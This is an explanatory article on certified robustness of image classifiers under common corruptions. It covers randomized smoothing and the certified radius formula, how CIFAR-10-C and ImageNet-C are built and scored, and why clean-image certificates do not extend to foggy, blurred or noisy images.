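# Certified robustness on corrupted images: measuring the average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

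## What do a certified radius and an image corruption mean?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ship" or "frog". Certified robustness is the area of machine learning that aims to prove that slightly altering an image will not change the classifier's prediction. Each proof applies to one image and gives a certified radius, and no alteration smaller than that radius changes the prediction. Researchers compare classifiers by averaging the radii over a test set. For years they used clean test sets, whose images come from the same distribution as the training images. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022) computed the same average on images degraded by corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, and described this as a new problem setting.

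### Adversarial perturbations and corruptions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes for a particular model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an image that the model misclassifies even though it is very close to a natural image with a known label. The attacker normally has the network's weights and uses them to find the direction in pixel space that raises the model's error fastest. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back if it is too far from the original, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. To a person, the result looks like the original.

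A corruption is a change to an image, such as fog, camera shake or heavy compression, that arises independently of the model and isn't designed to fool it. Corruptions are often large; fog, for example, changes nearly every pixel and is easy to see.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) express the difference in two formulas, where f is the classifier, x is an image and y is its true label.

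- Corruption robustness: the average, over corruptions c, of P(f(c(x)) = y)
- Adversarial robustness: the minimum, over changes δ of size less than b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

Corruption robustness is measured as an average, so rare failures barely change it. A classifier that misclassifies one foggy image in twenty still scores 95%. Worst-case robustness depends on the minimum over all possible small changes to an image, and the image counts as a failure if even one of them causes a misclassification. The two properties overlap somewhat in practice, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a network much more robust to everyday disturbances.

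The certified radius of a corrupted image is measured from the image after corruption. For a foggy image, it guarantees that no further change smaller than the radius will alter the classifier's prediction.

### Why tested defences kept breaking

Testing a defence by attacking it and counting how many images survive has often overestimated its robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the network, but none had a proof. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to decide how to change the image. Some did this by putting the image through a processing step that has no usable derivative. Standard attacks then failed, even though adversarial images still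 existed. Athalye and colleagues ran the image forward through this step but, when computing the gradient, treated the step as if it left the image unchanged. With this and two similar techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

By 2020, nearly everybody tested new defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, which almost nobody had done around 2017. This did not help much. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recently published defences they examined, most of which had been tested this way. A common fault was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already complained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be wrong.

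Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, is one defense that held up. It kept 47% accuracy on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, who did not dispute the claims made for it. But this could be known only after the attacks were run, and the result covers only those attacks. As Athalye and colleagues point out, the attacker needs one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method does. The defender cannot show this by testing, however extensive.

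A certificate guarantees that no attack within its radius can change the model's prediction. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe attacks and certificates as bounding a model's true robustness from opposite sides. Accuracy under attack overestimates it, because a better attack may be found, while certified accuracy underestimates it and remains a lower bound whatever attacks are found later.

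The underestimate can be large. Deciding exactly whether an adversarial example exists near an image is NP-complete for common networks, so practical methods compute a cautious bound and sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe. A small certified radius therefore does not prove that an attack exists just outside it. When radii shrink on corrupted images, the guarantee has become weaker, but the actual vulnerability may have grown by a different amount.

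### Randomized smoothing

Most measurements of the certified radius on corrupted images use randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced the radius formula that is now standard for this method.

The radius is a distance between images, and its unit depends on how pixel values are scaled. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each). Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, which is conventionally rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The l2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 steps, or a thousand pixels by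 8.

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier f. Given an image x, add random Gaussian noise to every number in it and ask f for a class. Do this over and over with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f gives its most frequent class on these noisy copies. If p_A is above one half, the prediction of g cannot change within an l2 distance of

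R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the horizontal axis with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 90% lies to the left of about 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

If σ = 0.25 and f answers "ship" on 90% of the noisy copies, then R = 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. The smoothed classifier answers "ship" for every image within that distance. An attacker could therefore move one pixel value by about 82 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about one and a half steps each, without changing the answer.

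The radius is far from linear in the top-class probability p_A. At the same noise level, a p_A of 0.6 gives a radius of only 0.06, while 0.99 gives 0.58 and 0.999 gives 0.77. Raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 adds almost as much radius as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. If something lowers p_A from 0.99 to 0.9, the smoothed prediction stays the same but the radius shrinks by 45%.

### Why agreement under noise implies stability

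The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud shifts with it. When the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the base classifier receives nearly the same mixture of noisy images, and its most frequent answer can hardly change.

To turn this into a number, suppose the worst about f. It answers "ship" on 90% of the original cloud, and the other 10% can lie anywhere. The arrangement that hurts most puts all of that 10% at the far end of the cloud, in the direction in which the attacker is about to move, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that nothing is worse than this, with an argument modelled on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two probability distributions apart. The boundary sits 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud.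 After the shift, the share of the cloud still on the "ship" side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a shift of 0.1 leaves at least 81% of the answers on "ship", and a shift of 0.2 leaves at least 68%. At 0.32 the guarantee reaches 50%, "ship" may lose its majority, and the certificate ends.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a shorter derivation of the same result. It proves that, for noise of standard deviation 1, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most the distance the image moves. For general σ, the limit is that distance divided by σ. If this value starts at 1.28 and has to fall to 0 before the prediction can flip, the image must move at least 1.28σ.

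Neither argument depends on what is inside f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, and it is why smoothing works with any classifier. It also means that the bound has to hold for the worst possible f. Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius can be certified from p_A alone, though a real network will usually be robust over a larger radius than the worst case, which has a flat boundary. In practice, people do not know p_A exactly. They use a cautious estimate from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability (usually 99.9%).

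Once σ is fixed, the certified radius depends on the image only through p_A. Fog can therefore shrink the radius only by making the base classifier's predictions agree less often under noise.

### Certified accuracy

One image gives one radius. To describe a whole test set, researchers pick a radius r and report the certified accuracy at r: the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. (Averaging the radii themselves, with wrong predictions counted as zero, gives the average certified radius.) Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

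| Noise level σ | Accuracy without any attack | Radius r | Certified accuracy at r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

The middle two rows describe the same classifier. It labels 57% of the images correctly, certifies 37% out to distance 1, and certifies only 19% out to distance 2. The second column shows the drawback of adding noise. Raising σ increases every radius for a given p_A, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to recognise, so p_A falls and some images are no longer classified correctly. Images with more pixels can take more noise per pixel before their subject becomes unrecognisable, so a radius of 0.5 is not equally hard to achieve on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

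Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that they involve no sampling and no chance of error. Interval bounds, for example, take the range of values that each pixel might have and carry it through the network layer by layer. Most work on large images still uses smoothing, because deterministic bounds are hard to keep tight in big networks. Such bounds did not reach ImageNet until *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023). The two-billion-parameter network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, compared with the 37% in the table from 2019.

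### Stable does not mean correct

The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not depend on the true label. If the base classifier answers "aeroplane" on 90% of the noisy copies of a ship, the radius is 0.32, the same as if it had answered "ship" on 90% of them.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, turned this into an attack. They searched for changes much larger than the certified radius but smooth and almost free of colour shifts, so that people would barely notice them. They tuned each change on hundreds of noisy copies of the image at once, so that the base classifier would give nearly all of them the same wrong class. One of their pictures shows a black swan that the smoothed classifier labels "hook", with a large certified radius. The certificate is true, since the smoothed classifier also labels all the images around that picture "hook".

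A large certified radius is poor evidence that a label is right. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the mislabelled fakes had an average radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for unmodified images, and their average was also larger at the other three noise levels. The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The fakes' average radius was about the same as that of unmodified images at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30) and clearly smaller at σ = 1 (0.64 against 1.04). Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found fakes with larger radii.

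A model can even be wrong because its prediction stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered what human labellers saw, while a certified model provably kept its original prediction.

Corruptions such as fog or blur can cause confident mistakes without any attacker, when the classifier assigns most of the noisy copies to the same wrong class. These mistakes add nothing to certified accuracy or the average certified radius, because the evaluator can use the test set's labels to identify them. A camera system on a foggy road has no labels to check against, only the prediction and its radius.

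## How are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C built?

Measuring how certified radii change under corruption requires corrupted images with known labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made such images by running image-processing programs over labeled test images. CIFAR-10-C comes from the CIFAR-10 test set, and ImageNet-C comes from the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. CIFAR-10-C is still in use. For example, *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a network's confidence stays reliable on unfamiliar images.

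### The fifteen corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose fifteen types of corruption from four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (typical of low light), shot noise (which arises because light arrives in discrete units) and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixel values, which bit errors can cause).
- Blur: defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur and zoom blur (from a camera moving rapidly towards an object).
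- Weather: snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation and JPEG compression.

The families say more about where a corruption comes from than about what it does to the pixels. Brightness counts as weather because daylight varies. Fog and contrast belong to different families, although both reduce the difference between light and dark. (For this reason among others, it can help to group the fifteen by spatial frequency instead, as Sun and colleagues did.)

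Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), so there are 75 combinations. CIFAR-10-C applies every combination to the same 10,000 test images, which gives 750,000 images in all. ImageNet-C applies them to 50,000 validation images, for 3.75 million. Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption from image to image, so the fog pattern, for example, differs between photographs.

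According to the dataset's record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption file starts with the 10,000 images at severity 1 and ends with the 10,000 at severity 5. All the files share one set of labels. Every corruption is applied to the same photographs, so in a full evaluation no corruption is tested on easier subjects than another.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide one extra corruption per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Researchers can use these four to adjust a model without tuning it to the fifteen test corruptions. The two groups are easy to mix up because the loading code in the detectors software library lists all nineteen alphabetically, and *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package for corrupting new images, also offers all nineteen. An average over all nineteen is not the standard fifteen-corruption score.

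### What a severity level does to an image

In the generation code, each severity level is a setting, usually one or two numbers. The values below come from yamle, a software library whose developers adapted the original code to handle different image sizes and replaced its motion blur routine. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Corruption and setting | Test set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
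| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Contrast: share kept | CIFAR-10-C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| | ImageNet-C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Fog: strength | CIFAR-10-C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| | ImageNet-C | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog: decay | CIFAR-10-C | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
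| | ImageNet-C | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Defocus blur: radius in pixels | CIFAR-10-C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| | ImageNet-C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Defocus blur: edge softening | CIFAR-10-C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | ImageNet-C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For Gaussian noise, the code adds a random number to every pixel value and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Randomized smoothing also adds Gaussian noise, often much more. At σ = 0.25, smoothing adds two and a half times as much noise as the strongest setting in CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, severity 4 roughly matches σ = 0.25, and severity 5 is well above it. Smoothing draws new noise for each copy of the image, whereas the corruption is added once, before copying, so every copy contains the same corruption noise.

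The contrast routine computes the image's mean colour and moves every pixel value towards it. Suppose an object has a dark part at 0.2 and a light part at 0.8, which are 153 steps apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At severity 5, the gap falls to about 23 steps on CIFAR-10-C and about 8 on ImageNet-C, so all the outlines remain but are very faint.

Fog is a little more complicated. The code first generates a random cloud map m, with values from 0 to 1. It starts from a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the points between, adding less random variation at each finer scale. The decay setting controls how fast that variation shrinks, so a lower value gives rougher fog. For an image x whose brightest value is 1, and a fog strength s, the result is

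foggy image = (x + s·m) / (1 + s)

With s = 1.5, this equals 0.4x + 0.6m, so the fog corruption reduces the original image's contrast to 40% and adds an unrelated cloud pattern at 60% strength. On ImageNet-C, severities 3 and 4 have the same fog strength and differ only in how rough the fog is.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a small disc around it. At severity 5, the disc covers 9 pixels on CIFAR-10-C and more than 300 on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, severities 1 to 3 use a disc radius below 1, which covers only the pixel itself, so all their blur comes from softening the disc's edge. At severity 1, the pixel's own value has about 85% of the weight in the average.

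The same severity number can therefore correspond to different corruption strengths on the two test sets. The weakest fog on ImageNet-C is as strong as the strongest fog on CIFAR-10-C, and the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C falls between severities 1 and 2 on ImageNet-C. Defocus blur is an exception relative to image width, since its blur radius at severity 5 is a little under 5% of the width on both sets (taking ImageNet images at their usual 224 pixels). When a model loses more of its certified radius on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, stronger corruption is one possible reason.

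### Severity 3 is not one level of difficulty

The severities rank different strengths of a single corruption. They do not put fog, noise and compression on a common scale, which would have no obvious unit.

The same severity level can be much harder for one corruption than for another. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, misclassifies 43.5% of clean images. Averaged over the five severities, its error is 56.5% with altered brightness, 60.7% with JPEG compression, 81.9% with fog, 85.3% with reduced contrast and 92.3% with impulse noise.

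Tuning the settings until AlexNet had the same error rate on each corruption would not fix this permanently, because difficulty also depends on the model. AlexNet's error rate is about ten percentage points higher on foggy images than on pixelated ones. For ResNet-50, a newer and more accurate network, the error rates calculated from the published scores are nearly equal, at about 54% on fog and 55% on pixelation.

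A comparison between corruptions applies only to the severity settings and the model tested. If fog at severity 3 shrinks a model's certified radius more than JPEG compression at severity 3 does, it doesn't follow that real fog is worse than real compression.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich's own score, mean corruption error (mCE), partly adjusts for these differences. Write E(f, c, s) for the share of images that a classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

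CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

mCE is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error means that a model gets the same credit for halving AlexNet's errors on brightness (to about 28%) as for halving them on impulse noise (to about 46%). The choice of AlexNet is a convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline will do, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, in which case the score is just the average error.

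ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, with an mCE of 76.7, but much of this improvement comes from its lower error on clean images, which is 23.9%. To account for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error from its error under corruption before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105 on this relative version, slightly worse than AlexNet. Its average error rises by about 37 percentage points under corruption, compared with about 35 for AlexNet.

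Certification papers have used the images from these test sets without the AlexNet baseline. They usually summarize results with mACR, a plain mean of the average certified radius over corruption types.

### Training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the fifteen test corruptions and ask researchers who do to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard cropping and mirroring.

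Smoothed classifiers don't fit this rule well. Their base classifiers normally train on images with added Gaussian noise, because they have to recognise noisy copies, and Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions. Shot noise and impulse noise are similar to it. A smoothed model's results on the noise corruptions are therefore weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

Excluding the test corruptions from training is not enough, because other changes to the training images can resemble them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with one kind of data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. The networks trained with geometric changes did far better than an ordinary network, while those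 trained with colour changes gained nothing. This is because the training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a shifted image look blurred.

To test this more widely, Mintun and colleagues measured how similar different image changes are. They passed clean and altered images through a network trained on ordinary images and recorded the average shift in its last hidden layer. Two changes count as similar if they produce similar shifts. They then trained with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations and measured how close each combination's nearest sampled alteration came to each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Closeness predicted lower error fairly well for twelve of the fifteen corruptions (rank correlation above 0.6), but predicted little for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

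Researchers could follow the rule against training on the fifteen corruptions and still unintentionally choose training methods that resemble them, which may have contributed to several years of improving benchmark scores.

### The second set of corruptions

Mintun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar to test how much of the progress on the original benchmarks carried over to new corruptions. They wrote 30 new corruptions, adapting many from image filters online. They then sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten, keeping the average error of an ordinary network within 1% of its error on the original benchmark. Without this limit, the search would probably have picked the most destructive corruptions. They selected the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from the original fifteen. They fixed this procedure before looking at how different training methods performed.

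CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar share only five corruptions: blue noise, brown noise, checkerboard, sparkles and inverse sparkles. CIFAR-10-C-bar adds circular motion blur, lines, pinch and twirl, ripple, and transverse chromatic aberration (colour fringes). ImageNet-C-bar adds plasma noise, Perlin noise, concentric sine waves, single-frequency waves and caustic refraction. Each corruption again has five severities, which are no better matched across corruptions than in the first set. An ordinary ImageNet network misclassifies 85% of images with concentric sine waves and 34% with Perlin noise.

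AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AutoAugment applies a learned selection of image changes, and DeepAugment distorts images by altering a network's internal representation of them.

| Training | Test images | Error on original set | Error on new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
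| Patch Gaussian | CIFAR-10 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary | ImageNet | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | ImageNet | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | ImageNet | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | ImageNet | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix do equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. This suggests that training on Gaussian noise, as smoothing requires, may not help with corruptions in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new ImageNet set than on ImageNet-C and two did slightly worse, so the new set does not seem to be harder for every model.

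Blue noise is far from the original corruptions by the distance measure used to design ImageNet-C-bar, but it is conceptually close to impulse noise, and every augmentation method helped with it. ImageNet-C-bar has only ten corruptions, so two of them can determine whether a method appears to work. Without blue noise and checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely better than the 57.4% from ordinary training.

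Sun and colleagues report certified radii on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which together are 125 times the size of the original test set. Certifying an image takes many queries, so they certified only 500 images per corruption and severity for CIFAR and 350 for ImageNet. They also found that the accuracy ranking of leading models changes from one corruption benchmark to another, and they built a third set, CIFAR-10-F, organised by spatial frequency.

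### Are the corruptions still unfamiliar?

Both sets are designed to test networks trained on fairly clean images. Test images are "out of distribution" when they differ systematically from the training data. Foggy or heavily compressed copies of ImageNet photographs are usually out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet. But many newer vision models learn from huge collections of web images, which include many blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures.

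In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution for such models. They searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar-looking pictures. They also used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. The distance from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own new benchmark, LAION-C.

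LAION-C has six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small image patches. Li and colleagues found that models which all performed well on a sixteen-class version of ImageNet-C differed widely on LAION-C. They take the lower accuracy on LAION-C as a further sign that its distortions are less familiar. This evidence is weaker, because they tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard vision model could only guess, so low accuracy at that level partly reflects the tuning. At the two strongest levels, the patches hide about 90% of the object.

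The argument that web-trained models have seen blur, noise and compression is still convincing, if only because such images are easy to find. How much they have seen is less clear, because Li and colleagues did not count the corrupted images in LAION, and a distance of 40 has no agreed meaning except in comparison with other distances. Blur in general may well be common while zoom blur at severity 5 is rare.

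Whether ImageNet-C is out of distribution therefore depends on the model's training set. A web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or it may have seen many like these in training. The second explanation is fine if the goal is a camera that works in fog, but it gives less reason to expect the model to handle a corruption that nobody thought to test.

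Sun and colleagues (2022) certified networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so most of these corruptions were unfamiliar to the networks, with noise corruptions the main exception. For a later certified model that starts from web-scale training, researchers would need to check whether the training data included these corruptions before comparing its radii with those of Sun and colleagues as evidence of generalisation. Its certificates would be valid whether or not it had seen the corruptions in training.

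## Why does a guarantee for clean images not cover their corrupted versions?

Each certificate covers a ball around one image, and the average certified radius (ACR) on a clean test set is the mean radius of balls centred on clean images.

A foggy version of a test image is a different point in the same space. The original's certificate covers it only if it lies inside the certified ball around the original, where the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to give the same label. The foggy image usually lies outside that ball. The classifier may still label it correctly, and may even have a large certified radius there, but checking this requires classifying a new set of noisy copies made from the foggy image.

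Every certificate issued for a clean image remains true even when radii shrink on corrupted images. Sun and colleagues write that weather-like corruptions make the guarantees of randomized smoothing useless, which is a reasonable worry about deployment. The average certified radius does not carry over, because it was measured on clean images and a camera in fog takes different ones.

### How far a corruption moves an image

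Suppose we brighten a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.1 to every pixel value, which is about 25 of the 255 steps. (A few values would hit the top of the range, which we can ignore.) The image has 3,072 values, so it moves a distance of

√(3072 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5

At σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius with the usual 100,000 noisy copies is about 0.95, even if the base classifier gives the same answer on all of them. The brightened image is almost six times that far from the clean one. An ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same brightening moves it by 38.8. That is about twenty times the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5, which is about 1.9.

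Smoothing with more noise makes the balls bigger, but not nearly big enough. For the largest possible radius to reach 5.5, the noise level would have to be about 1.45, on pixel values that only run from 0 to 1. The ImageNet photograph would need a noise level of about 10. The base classifier's input would then be almost entirely noise.

The benchmark's settings allow similar estimates for the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The estimates below are for a hypothetical but ordinary image whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 from the mean colour, 0.3 from the fog pattern and 0.05 from the average of the neighbouring pixels.

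| Corruption | Distance moved at severity 1 | Distance moved at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Contrast | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| Fog | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Defocus blur | 0.4 | 2.5 |

At σ = 0.25, a certificate can cover only the mildest defocus blur, and only for images whose radius is above 0.4. At σ = 1, the largest possible radius is about 3.8, so a certificate can also cover mild noise, fog and contrast loss, but few images have radii that large under such heavy noise. Certificates can cover less of ImageNet-C, because even its mildest Gaussian noise moves an image by a distance of about 31.

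### Why the noisy copies do not help

The noisy copies used for smoothing are even further from the original than the brightened image. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9 away. It may seem odd that the certificate stops at 0.95 if the base classifier can handle these copies.

Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so it typically moves an image by only 0.25 along any one direction chosen in advance. Brightening moves the image by 5.5 in a single direction, which is 22 standard deviations of the noise. The distribution of noisy copies around the brightened image therefore barely overlaps the distribution around the original, so the base classifier's predictions on one don't limit its predictions on the other.

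The formula for a shifted cloud gives the same result. If the top-class probability is 0.9999 on the original image, the guaranteed probability after a shift of 5.5 is Φ(3.7 − 22), which is effectively zero. The real probability may still be close to 1, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

### What the clean score does imply

The clean score still implies something about nearby images, because certified radii cannot change abruptly. Write p_y(x) for the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class y on noisy copies of x, and let

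r(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_y(x))

When r(x) is positive, the base classifier is right on more than half of the noisy copies, so the smoothed prediction is correct and the image contributes its certified radius, r(x), to the ACR. Otherwise, the image contributes zero.

By the result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, r is 1-Lipschitz: it changes by at most the distance the image moves. For example, if an image has a radius of 0.6 and a corruption moves it by 0.2, the corrupted image has a radius of at least 0.4. (A ball of radius 0.4 around the new point fits inside the old ball.) Averaging over the test set gives

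ACR on corrupted images ≥ ACR on clean images − mean displacement

where the mean displacement is the average distance between an image and its corrupted version. The inequality is exact for the true radii, and estimates from a finite number of noisy copies can miss it slightly.

For most corruptions, this bound is too weak to be useful. For the brightened CIFAR-10 images, the right-hand side is at most 0.95 − 5.5, or about −4.6, but an ACR is never negative anyway. The bound is useful only if the mean displacement is smaller than the clean ACR. Even if a model reached the largest possible radius on every clean image, this would require pixel values to typically change by less than about 4 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, and about 1 step on ImageNet at σ = 0.5.

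Bounding each image's radius separately gives a somewhat better bound on the average, since no radius can be less than zero. Suppose one image has a radius of 0.9 and the corruption moves it by 0.4, while another has a radius of 0.1 and moves by 1.0. Subtracting the average distance from the average radius gives 0.5 − 0.7, which is negative. Image by image, the corrupted versions have radii of at least 0.5 and 0, for an average of at least 0.25. This helps if a corruption barely moves some of the images, but not for uniform brightening, which moves every image well beyond its radius.

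An empty bound allows a total loss of certified radius, but the largest drop that Sun and colleagues report for a group of CIFAR-10-C corruptions is 54%. The bound also depends only on distance, which predicts the radius poorly. When Sun and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images a distance of exactly 4 in different directions, the average radius stayed high for some patterns and fell below 0.3 for others.

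### Certifying brightness and contrast directly

If pixel distance is a poor measure of fog or brightness, one could instead try to prove that the corruption itself doesn't change the prediction. Li, Weber and colleagues do this for a range of image transformations in *TSS* (2021). They list the large pixel distances as one of the two main obstacles, and they avoid it with transformation-specific smoothing, which randomly varies the settings of a transformation instead of the pixel values.

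For brightness and contrast there are two settings. The transformation adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies the result by e^k:

φ(x) = e^k(x + b)

Each copy of the image gets random values of k and b, so the cloud of copies has two dimensions instead of thousands.

Brightness on its own works like an ordinary pixel attack, because brightening an image by 0.1 and then by a random amount is the same as brightening it once by a random amount that is 0.1 larger. The corruption therefore shifts the distribution of random amounts by 0.1. Li and colleagues drew the random amount b with a standard deviation of 0.4 in their ImageNet experiments, so this shift is a quarter of a standard deviation. With pixel noise at σ = 0.5, the same brightness change is 78 standard deviations. The brightness certificate covers a shift of 0.1 if the base classifier gives its top class on at least 60% of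 the copies, and a shift of 0.4 if it does so on at least 84%.

Contrast makes this harder. If we apply the settings (k, b) and then random settings (k₀, b₀), the contrast settings add up to k + k₀, but the brightness becomes b + e^(−k)b₀. The change in contrast has stretched or shrunk the brightness noise. Li and colleagues therefore work in two steps. They first bound how far the top-class probability can fall when the brightness noise changes width, which gives a corrected probability p. They then apply the usual argument about shifted clouds, and the prediction is safe whenever

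√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ and τ are the standard deviations of the random contrast and brightness settings.

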